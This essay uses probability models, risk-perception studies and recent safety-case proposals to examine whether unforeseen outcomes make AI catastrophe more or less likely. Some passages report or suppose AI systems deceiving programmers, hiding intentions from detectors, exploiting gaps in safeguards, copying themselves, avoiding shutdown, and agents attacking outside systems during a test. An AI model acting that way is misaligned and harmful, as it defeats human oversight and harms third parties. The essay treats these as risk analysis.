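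Yudkowsky admits in *AGI Ruin* that some of his analysis must be wrong, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". For someone as pessimistic as he is, an error in the unhopeful direction could mean that catastrophe comes sooner or in a different way, but it could hardly make catastrophe more likely. In *On AGI Ruin*, Mowshowitz describes the essay as a list of reasons why AGI will kill everyone "Unless Something Very Unexpected Happens". On that view, nearly all the remaining chance of survival depends on surprises.

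### Does default failure assume what is in dispute?

Several commenters on Langosco's post object that he assumed his conclusion. One can't see how to reach default failure without the standard model of AI risk, in which an accident produces a superintelligence with a random and unfriendly goal, and sceptics reject exactly that model. This commenter later adds that the main question is whether past accidents are evidence about existential catastrophe, and agrees that if they are, a very high estimate of the risk follows. Someone who appears to be Langosco accepts in reply that default failure needs supporting arguments about AI, and that the post alone shouldn't convince a sceptic.

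Another commenter explains the objection with an imaginary bomb made from a highly reactive chemical that nobody has yet produced. Once the bomb exists, any surprise while handling it is likely to be bad. But the chemical might be impossible to make or store, or it might not react at all, and the sceptic is uncertain about these possibilities. For AI, the equivalent questions would include whether anyone can build a system with godlike powers and whether even very strong AI might be easy to align.

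We can use this to test how far a pessimist should trust her own r. Suppose her q is 0.90, and the chance of catastrophe is 95% after a surprise that leaves her basic assumptions intact and 5% after a surprise that overturns one of them. Her r will be as high as her q only if a surprise has about a 94% chance of leaving her assumptions intact. If that chance is 50%, her r is 0.50.

The objection also applies to the optimists' arguments. Cowen's comparison of AI with fire and printing assumes that AI will be a technology people use for their own purposes, and Hayek's account of markets is about people pursuing their own ends. If AI systems come to act for themselves, both may be unreliable for predicting AI's effects.

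### Reasons that may already be in the estimate

Some of the most common reasons for pessimism are about AI in general. Whether they add any information about surprises depends on how someone arrived at q.

Engineers can't test a safeguard against a danger that nobody has thought of, so lack of testing does bear on unforeseen dangers. Yudkowsky adds that some dangers won't show up in weaker systems. For example, he expects that only a very capable system would deliberately behave well to deceive its programmers. If we know nothing else and guess that this problem is about average in how early it appears, then around half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear even later. Someone whose low q depends on successful tests therefore has a reason to set r higher. But if her q is already high because nobody has tested anything properly, she has already taken the lack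 of testing into account.

Not understanding an AI system is a reason for a large u, which is easy to confuse with a reason for a high r. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and security, explains that nobody can look at the 500 billion numbers inside a model and see what behaviour they encode. It relays a comparison with parents, who have hardly any idea how their baby's DNA will affect its behaviour. But parents don't usually expect a catastrophe, because they know a great deal about how children turn out. To estimate r for an AI system, we also need to know how similar systems behave.

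If an AI is working against its safeguards, unforeseen outcomes could be much worse than foreseen ones. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI will consider options that people don't, and that training a system against a detector of bad intentions partly teaches it to hide them. Such an AI looks for whatever the defenders have missed and uses only what serves its purposes. In the earlier example with a hundred possible outcomes, suppose people think of only 4 of the 20 catastrophes and 36 of the 80 safe outcomes. Their q is 0.10 but their r is 16/60, or about 0.27. With the same u of 0.6, their overall credence should again be 0.20, so this time admitting ignorance doubles the estimate. But the argument depends on the AI having goals that conflict with ours, which many sceptics doubt. And a forecaster who wrote down "a hostile AI beats our safeguards in some way we can't predict" has already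 included that possibility in q.

Another argument is that very few of the goals an AI could have are compatible with human survival. If something unforeseen gives it a goal more or less at random, r should be close to 1. But this assumes that all possible goals are equally likely, and developers don't pick goals at random. Someone who accepts the argument for AI in general will also have a high q, so the argument gives her no reason to change her estimate when she admits ignorance. It matters more to someone who has a low q and trusts developers to choose good goals, because something unforeseen could prevent the AI from adopting them.

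The optimists' most general reason is that people respond to trouble as it appears. *Wizards and prophets of AI draft for comment* treats making technology safer as part of progress, and Cowen supports work on alignment for the same reason that people improve other technologies. People can react to problems they didn't predict, but they can react to foreseen problems as well, and can also prepare for those. Adaptation alone therefore doesn't put r below q, and the lack of preparation may put r above q. Adaptation gives a forecaster reason to lower her estimate only if her scenarios assumed that nobody would react, and then she should lower q too.

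To adapt, people must also survive their first serious mistake. After a failed rocket launch, engineers can study the wreckage and try again. Yudkowsky argues that with AI they will have to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. They can learn from weaker systems before that, but not from a fatal failure. He has also compared AI with rockets. A commenter on *The rocket alignment problem part 2* objects that rocket engineers chose to improve their designs through repeated attempts, so their history doesn't show what happens when a project has to be perfect the first time.

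One person who replied to Langosco thinks repeated attempts are likely for AI too, if AGI develops from language models whose reasoning people can read and correct. Adaptation could then lower r a lot, because most surprises would come while people still had time to respond. But adaptation can't lower r for surprises where the first serious failure is sudden and fatal.

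## How could a claimed lean in the unforeseen be tested?

People have offered plausible reasons for setting r above q and plausible reasons for setting it below, so plausibility alone can't settle which way the unforeseen leans. Anyone who relies on such a reason should be able to answer four questions about it:

- Is it about r, or would it apply just as well to possibilities already on the list?
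- Has it already gone into q?
- What observation would have counted against it?
- Is the lean large enough to matter?

### Putting a reason to the test

To check whether a reason is about r, a forecaster can imagine learning that her list is complete. A reason that is only about unforeseen possibilities would then no longer affect her estimate. A reason that would still change it just as much is about q. For example, competition between AI companies makes many known dangers worse, so it would matter even if nobody had overlooked anything. It affects the gap between r and q only if it worsens unforeseen dangers even more than known ones.

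A collection of nasty surprises fails for a different reason, which is that it leaves out the harmless ones. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes six ways experts have overlooked paths to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner didn't realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Such cases, like the list of dangers discovered since 1930, support a larger u, but they don't show what share of surprises are harmful.

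Double counting is easiest to see when a reason is part of someone's general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of work by people who disagreed about the danger. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and so that rapid extinction is unlikely. The concerned participants started by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each assumption had already shaped the estimates of the people who held it. A sceptic who then argued that surprises will be mild because the world changes slowly would be using the same assumption twice. To check whether q already includes the assumption, she can estimate q again without it and see if the answer changes.

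The worrier in Carlsmith's anecdote accepted empirical arguments only when they supported concern, and he can't say what observation would have counted against his view. Carlsmith sees the same attitude in people who treat every bad sign as support for their view but its absence as no evidence. Suppose someone at 10% thinks that visible warning signs are 60% likely if AI is heading for catastrophe and 30% likely if it isn't. Seeing the signs would raise her estimate to about 18%, so a proper search that finds none must lower it, here to about 6%.

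A pessimist could believe that everything will look fine until shortly before disaster. This view is coherent, and Carlsmith takes it seriously. But if warning signs are equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, neither their presence nor their absence should change how worried she is. An optimist who treats every accident that people survive as proof that they adapt should also be able to describe an accident that would have changed her mind, such as one that took far longer to fix than she expected.

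The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did better than the worrier by looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Finding such capabilities would make the sceptics more concerned, since they gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration. Not finding them would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing them.

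A reason can survive all of this and still make hardly any difference. With a q of 0.10 and a u of 0.3, the considered possibilities contribute 0.07 to the overall credence. Doubling the estimate to 0.20 therefore requires:

0.07 + 0.3r = 0.20, so r ≈ 0.43

More than four in ten of the futures decided by something unforeseen would have to end in catastrophe. The estimate cannot be halved, because the 0.07 would remain even if none of those futures ended in catastrophe.

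| Overall credence she wants to reach | Value of r she has to defend |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.05 | None |

For any q and u, doubling the estimate requires an r of q + q/u, and halving it requires an r of q − q/(2u). If u is below one half, the r needed for halving is negative, so someone who thinks she has probably listed whatever will matter can't halve her estimate by appealing to the unforeseen. An argument that surprises are "usually worse than expected" is of little use until its author says how much worse, because an r of 0.13 and an r of 0.43 both fit that description.

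### Causes left off the list

People tend to overlook what isn't in front of them, and psychologists have measured how much. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge why a car won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The full version had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the named branches. Each student saw one version and estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

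Students who noticed what was missing from a short tree would have moved its share into "all other problems". The researchers worked out how large that share should have been from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They also repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues report the results:

| Who saw the short tree | Branches removed | Share "other" should have had | Share they gave it |
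|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.468 | 0.140 |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 0.611 | 0.227 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 0.441 | 0.215 |

Judging by the estimates of other people who saw the full tree, the students gave "other" about a third of the share it should have had, and the mechanics gave it about half. The experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list they see, but because it didn't compare those answers with repair records, it doesn't show that the full tree gave accurate ones.

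Later research supports the general finding. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations and concluded that biased availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

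This is a good reason for a forecaster thinking about AI to make u larger than feels natural. It isn't direct evidence about r, because every branch of the tree was a way to fail, and the researchers asked only about cars that had failed.

The difference matters even if she accepts the experiment as a guide and decides that 47% of her probability of catastrophe should come from causes she hasn't listed. The experiment doesn't determine which values of u and r she should use to reach that share. With a q of 0.10, a u of 0.47 and an r of 0.10 would produce it and leave her overall credence at 0.10. A u of 0.3 and an r of about 0.21 would also produce it, but would raise her credence to 0.13.

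In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This suggests that people with a short list of dangers underestimate the total risk. The study didn't include a list of safeguards, so it can't show whether people neglect missing safeguards just as much.

Other experiments in *Facts vs. Fears* also support a larger u without favouring a direction. When people are asked for lower and upper limits that have a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, the true value should fall outside them 2% of the time, but it does so 20–50% of the time. Someone who is sure that her scenarios cover nearly everything may be making the same mistake, but a value outside the limits can be either too high or too low.

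### Do estimates move too much?

Another check uses a record of how someone's estimates change over time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that works even if nobody knows what the right estimates would have been. It measures movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at a probability of one half and zero at 0 and 1. If a person learns coherently, her total movement should on average equal the fall in her uncertainty.

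Suppose she is about to see two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, so her movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, so her movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so her average movement is 3/16, the same as her initial uncertainty.

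The general proof needs only conservation of expected evidence. When a probability moves from p to p′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The person knows 2p − 1 before she sees the evidence, and p − p′ averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. If movement keeps exceeding the fall in uncertainty over many questions, she is changing her estimates more than the evidence justifies.

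Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, making 593,218 estimates in all. Their estimates moved 20% more than those of coherent reasoners would have. People whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, so it seems to be a fairly stable habit. Excess movement means that the estimates tended to go back towards 50% more often than they should have. It doesn't mean that they were too high or too low on average.

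The test is also weak when applied to one person's estimate of one event. Someone whose estimate is 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so if she is coherent, her average movement can't be more than 0.09. By the same reasoning that gave the 1/x rule, she has at most a 5% chance of reaching twenty times that, or 1.8. Each swing between 10% and 20% adds only 0.01, so she would have to make 180 such swings before this bound gave strong evidence that she was incoherent.

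A forecaster with a mistaken r may update correctly on every piece of evidence but start from the wrong estimate. Augenblick and Rabin simulated such reasoners, who started at 60% when the right figure was 50%. With 100 separate questions, the movement test detected them in 6% of simulations, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. A simpler test, which checks whether estimates change in one direction on average, detected them 52% of the time with 100 questions but only 11% with ten. AI catastrophe is a single question, so a predictable drift in someone's estimates of it would be very hard to tell from bad luck.

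### Have forecasts about AI drifted?

Too few estimates of AI catastrophe have been recorded to reveal a drift. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its project in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

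| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

One group's median rose by a fifth and the other's fell by a fifth, so there was no common lean. Many participants said the arguments they heard during the project weren't what changed their estimates. They also didn't expect the next few years to settle much. The answer to one of the best questions they found, due in 2030, would close only about 5% of the gap, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair.

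The record on the speed of AI progress looks more one-sided. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account of an earlier tournament that began in 2022, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term progress. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that occurred. One such miss would prove little, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Several misses can also share a cause, such as a better training method that raises scores on many benchmarks, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. Still, the results are a reason to think these forecasters leaned toward underestimating the speed of AI progress.

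An error about the speed of AI progress does not imply an error about the risk of catastrophe. In the 2023 project, sceptics gave a 90% chance and concerned participants an 88% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by that year differed by a factor of more than 150. The two groups disagreed about what would happen after such AI arrived. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

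To infer a higher risk from faster progress, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much danger the extra speed adds. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave median risks of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, which makes her overall estimate 4%. If progress turns out to be rapid, her estimate more than doubles, to 10%. But she has learned nothing about r, because she had already considered rapid progress and had only given it too low a probability.

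Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are even harder to use as evidence of a lean. The forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Futures Project, a research group, have both moved their published dates later as well as earlier. Augenblick and Rabin prove that such changes in a series of expected values can't be judged a sign of indecision without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. For dates, the squared changes should on average add up to the fall in the variance, a measure of how widely the possible dates are spread.

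Suppose a forecaster's average date is 2035, and she moves it three years later, then back to 2035. The squared changes add up to 9 + 9 = 18. If her standard deviation was 10 years, her variance was 100, and changes of this size are not unusual. If it was two years, her variance was only 4, and a coherent forecaster would have had at most a 22% chance of moving so much. This test is harder to apply to many published dates because they are medians, and the rule applies only to averages. We also can't tell from a date's movement whether AI will be safe when it arrives.

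### Scoring the surprises of 2026

Suppose a forecaster lists every way she thinks AI might develop in 2026, and two events then surprise her. AI agents attack outside computer systems during a test, and a developer responds by pausing some of its training. The first surprise seems bad and the second good.

She should first check whether the surprises were missing from her list. Carlsmith describes looking at the AI news of early 2023 and thinking "it's just like they said", because people had worried for years about AI agents running loose on the internet and companies racing each other. Some of the news that surprised long-time worriers was good, such as how much sympathy the public showed for their concerns. If she had listed agents that escape from their tests, then the attack was a possibility she had considered, even if it shocked her, so it may change q but isn't a sample of the unforeseen.

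Even if both events were missing, she can't count catastrophes among them, because neither has decided how AI will turn out. She needs a substitute, such as whether each surprise made catastrophe more or less likely. This assumes that everyday surprises lean the same way as the rare ones that decide the outcome, and they may not.

People could even disagree about whether each event was good or bad. The attack shows that AI agents will do things their developers didn't intend, but it also warns people while they can still act. The company's existing safeguards weren't enough, yet its pause shows that it will slow down when something goes wrong. She should write down beforehand what will count as good or bad, because if she decides afterward, she can make almost any year confirm what she already thought.

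To see how much she could learn from such a record, suppose she considers two views equally likely. On the gloomy view, 60% of surprises are bad and r is 0.40. On the hopeful view, 40% are bad and r is 0.02. The link between the share of bad surprises and r is an assumption of the example. With a q of 0.10 and a u of 0.3, her estimate starts at 13.3%. Each bad surprise multiplies the odds of the gloomy view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each good one divides them by 1.5.

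| Surprises recorded | Probability of the gloomy view | Overall credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 13.3% |
| One bad | 60% | 14.4% |
| One bad, one good | 50% | 13.3% |
| Four bad, one good | 77% | 16.4% |
| One bad, four good | 23% | 10.2% |

The attack and the pause cancel out. Five surprises, four of them bad, raise her estimate by only about three points. To be 95% sure of the gloomy view, she would need eight more bad surprises than good ones. If the gloomy view is true, that would take around 40 surprises on average.

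Those 40 would have to be independent, but the developer paused training because of the attack, so she can't count the attack and the pause as independent. Four bad surprises that all come from one flaw in one model should count as little more than one surprise.

She would also need a fair way of collecting them. News reports would probably give her a skewed sample. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers that ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many people. An AI agent that attacks a company is a better story than a safeguard that works unexpectedly well, so a log based on headlines may contain too many bad surprises even if good ones are more common.

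People are also likely to read too much into a short record. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021, *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A single surprise in the example is weak evidence and justifies a change of about one percentage point. Someone who jumps from 13% to 30% after reading about the attack has either learned something the example leaves out or overreacted.

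Two views would be much easier to tell apart if their predictions were further apart. If the gloomy view implied that 90% of surprises are bad and the hopeful view that only 10% are, and both started out equally likely, two independent bad surprises in a row would make the gloomy view about 99% likely. But "surprises are usually bad" and "people usually cope" don't imply figures like these, and both are compatible with almost any mix of good and bad news.

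## Who has to supply the reason, and who has to act without one?

Someone who claims that the unforeseen leans towards safety or towards danger has to give a reason, because neither follows from ignorance. This is the epistemic burden of proof. The practical burden of proof is about whether those who want to go ahead or those who want to stop must justify their plans while the probability is still in dispute. A company deciding whether to start training a new AI system faces this question because it can't wait until everyone agrees on r, the catastrophe rate of the unforeseen.

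In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so harmful, as the philosopher Huw Price explains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). A juror who thinks the defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should therefore vote to acquit, without changing that estimate. By contrast, the philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, points out that emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms about heart attacks in order to miss as few real ones as possible. A doctor can admit a patient without believing that the patient is probably having a heart attack.

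### Who owes a reason for r?

The epistemic burden falls on anyone who claims a lean, but also on anyone who asserts the symmetry baseline, that r equals q. Without a reason, she can use q as a working value, but she hasn't shown that the two are equal. Similarly, an optimist's failure to support a low r doesn't show that r is high.

A harder objection is that the rule favours whatever number a person starts with. If appeals to ignorance change nothing, someone at 0.1% and someone at 90% can both stay where they are and demand proof from the other. Sceptics often presume safety on the grounds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but "people will keep control of AI" is also a claim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, accuses Yann LeCun of assuming that humans will always set the agenda for AI, when the question is whether they can. He also thinks Eliezer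 Yudkowsky's claim that superintelligence will kill us by default is a large, unproven assumption. The rule about r is no defence against either criticism, because it covers only what ignorance adds to an estimate, and LeCun and Yudkowsky still have to defend the estimate itself.

Someone who says nothing about r still has the burden, because holding an overall credence, a q and a u commits her to the one value of r that fits them, even if she has never thought about it. She could avoid committing to one value by holding a range of credences, but she would still have to decide whether the training run goes ahead.

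### When stopping pays

Caution doesn't require a higher probability of catastrophe. Suppose stopping costs B, a catastrophe would cost L, and stopping lowers the probability of catastrophe by d. On average it avoids a loss of d × L, so it pays when:

d × L > B

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a delay in training would do 5. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. People may differ in their estimates of both the risk and how much the delay would reduce it.

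| Probability without the delay | Probability with it | Expected loss avoided | Is the delay worth 5 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.8% | 2 | No |
| 10% | 9% | 10 | Yes |
| 2% | 1% | 10 | Yes |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 | No |

The most worried person opposes the delay because she thinks it would hardly help, while the person whose estimate is 2% supports it without needing to become more worried. The estimate still matters at the bottom of the table, because a delay can't remove more risk than there is.

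Admitting ignorance can also change which precaution is worth taking without changing the probability. Suppose someone at 10% can spend 15 units on either of two precautions. A safeguard against the dangers on her list would remove a fifth of the risk from them. A delay would remove only a tenth of that risk, but it would also remove a third of any unforeseen risk by giving people time to notice problems nobody had thought of. If she thinks her list is complete, the safeguard avoids a loss of 20 and the delay a loss of 10, so she chooses the safeguard. If she instead admits a u of 0.3 and sets r equal to q, her probability is still 10%, but 3 of those 10 points come from unforeseen dangers. The safeguard then avoids a loss of 14 and the delay a loss of 17, so she should choose the delay.

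People who disagree about the probability may still agree about what to do. Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whom Marcus quotes, recommends first working out which probabilities would change the decision. If a delay removes a tenth of the risk but loses 5 units of value, it is worthwhile for anyone whose estimate is above 5%. The middle half of the experts in the December 2024 survey gave answers from 1% to 25%, so they would be split. If the delay lost only half a unit, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and all of them should accept it. Who has the practical burden matters mainly when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as in the first case.

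### The *Challenger* launch

Price's title is a slogan for a familiar rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had concluded that launching below freezing was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether they were supposed to wait until April. The managers then overruled the engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe enough.

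NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Over a hundred launches, the chance of losing at least one shuttle would be 0.1% at the first rate and 63% at the second.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a safer standard for AI. He estimates about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and proposes this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the human species from AI. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey, 10%, is a million times higher. Even David Thorstad's figure of one in five million is twice the limit.

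Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. He replies that NASA had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough expert judgements. The second is that claiming a big enough disaster, however unlikely, would justify forbidding almost anything. Price grants that this is reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply here, because experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

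His argument is strongest as a case for listening to warnings and investigating them, which takes little effort. He is responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, and he says he takes no side on how large the risk is. His aviation limit is weaker, because it ignores what we would have to give up to meet it. If only the size of the disaster counted, we could hold AI to the same expected number of deaths that NASA's managers aimed for. They aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of seven deaths, which for eight billion people is equivalent to a risk of about one in 110 trillion. Nobody could show that any important technology is that safe.

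### A 1% chance within a decade

The philosopher Richard Chappell makes a similar argument, starting from when superintelligence might arrive. He sees no barrier in principle to building it, and thinks a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that someone will do so within five years, let alone ten. He argues that if we can't be confident humanity would survive superintelligence, even a 1% chance of it arriving within a decade is a credible near-term risk that calls for urgent investigation and spending on precautions.

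One critic replies that superintelligence could arrive in so many different decades that each has a probability far below 1%, and that there is little evidence for favoring this one. Chappell answers that it is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has made surprising progress and many experts are worried. The critic then points to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 about designs for a programmable computer. They seemed a huge advance at the time, but the first general-purpose electronic computer took another hundred years. Chappell can accept this example because he is defending a 1% chance, which implies that superintelligence would fail to arrive in 99 of 100 such decades.

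Another participant calculates the risk differently, assuming a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives within a century. Spreading that chance evenly gives each decade 2.5%. Dividing by five to give later decades more weight still leaves 0.5% for the next decade, which he considers worth worrying about.

The critic also says that AI risk is no longer neglected, and that nobody can do useful safety research on technology that doesn't exist. Both points concern d, the amount by which more spending would lower the risk, so they would count against Chappell's conclusion even if his 1% were right. The second is harder to defend now that companies are delaying training to fix problems in their existing systems.

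Chappell's 1% is the probability that superintelligence arrives, not the probability of catastrophe. If superintelligence would then cause a catastrophe one time in ten, the risk is 0.1%, as in the last row of the table, where a delay that lost 5 units was not worth it. A research programme that used 0.05 units and removed a tenth of that risk would be worth it, because it would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 units. High stakes can therefore justify research even when the probability of catastrophe is too low to justify stopping.

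### Can precaution forbid everything?

Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, nobody should do something that might cause grave harm until they have shown that it is safe. The usual objection is that this can forbid every option, including restriction. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because the benefits are so great. If he is right that a halt might cause grave harm, the strong principle also forbids halting until someone has shown that it is safe.

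The cost threshold avoids this problem because it includes the risks of both options. Suppose a delay lowers the risk from one company's systems by 1 percentage point but raises the risk from a less careful rival by 0.7. The net reduction of 0.3 points avoids an expected loss of 3 units, so the delay is no longer worth 5 units. Marcus is right that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction", but here delaying and going ahead are both actions that carry risks.

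### Safety cases

Several recent proposals put the practical burden on developers by asking them for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Under these proposals, a developer who can't make one has to wait, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

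OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accepted part of this burden in 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and requires safeguards during development too for "Critical" capability. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting "more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

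On 28 September, OpenAI made this a general position. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

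*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes a procedure in which someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the safety case and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the deployment of finished models. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

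Proposed laws divide the burden differently. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk or missed safety standards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

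| Proposal | What happens while people disagree about safety |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines for training runs | The run waits until the safety case has passed review without a veto |
| Amodei's power to block | The developer can go ahead unless the authorities intervene |
| Amodei's waiting period | The developer waits for a fixed time, which an agency can extend |
| Casar and Sanders's ban | Nobody may build superintelligent AI, whatever they can show |

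On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could change as safeguards improved.

### The case against putting the burden on developers

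Waiting has serious drawbacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays, and that its monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. People outside the companies also lose if useful systems arrive later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes the limits but also lists scientific discovery, medical treatments and defence against cyberattacks among the reasons to keep building.

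In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects society to regulate AI too heavily because he thinks it has generally done so with other technologies. If he is right, anyone who campaigns for a stricter burden makes the error worse. But showing that people lean towards overregulation requires a record that includes technologies they regulated too lightly. Barnett also considers AI systems whose goals conflict with ours comparable to humans in moral value. He may therefore see a smaller loss (L) in a future that such systems control, and anyone with a smaller L should accept fewer precautions.

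Other critics worry about who would judge the evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays an objection to Amodei's plan from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He calls the regulator a single point of failure and expects the established companies to write the rules and shut out competitors. Developers would also have a conflict of interest as judges, since they want their runs to go ahead. OpenAI has brought in four outside groups to examine its models and safeguards, but Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

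A strict enough standard would also be impossible to meet. Suppose a developer argues that the risk from a new model is one in 10 million, which is Price's limit. If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, a hundred times the limit. The developer could improve the argument, but could hardly rule out a mistake that nobody has noticed. A regulator who insisted on Price's limit would in practice be imposing a ban, and would have to justify a ban.

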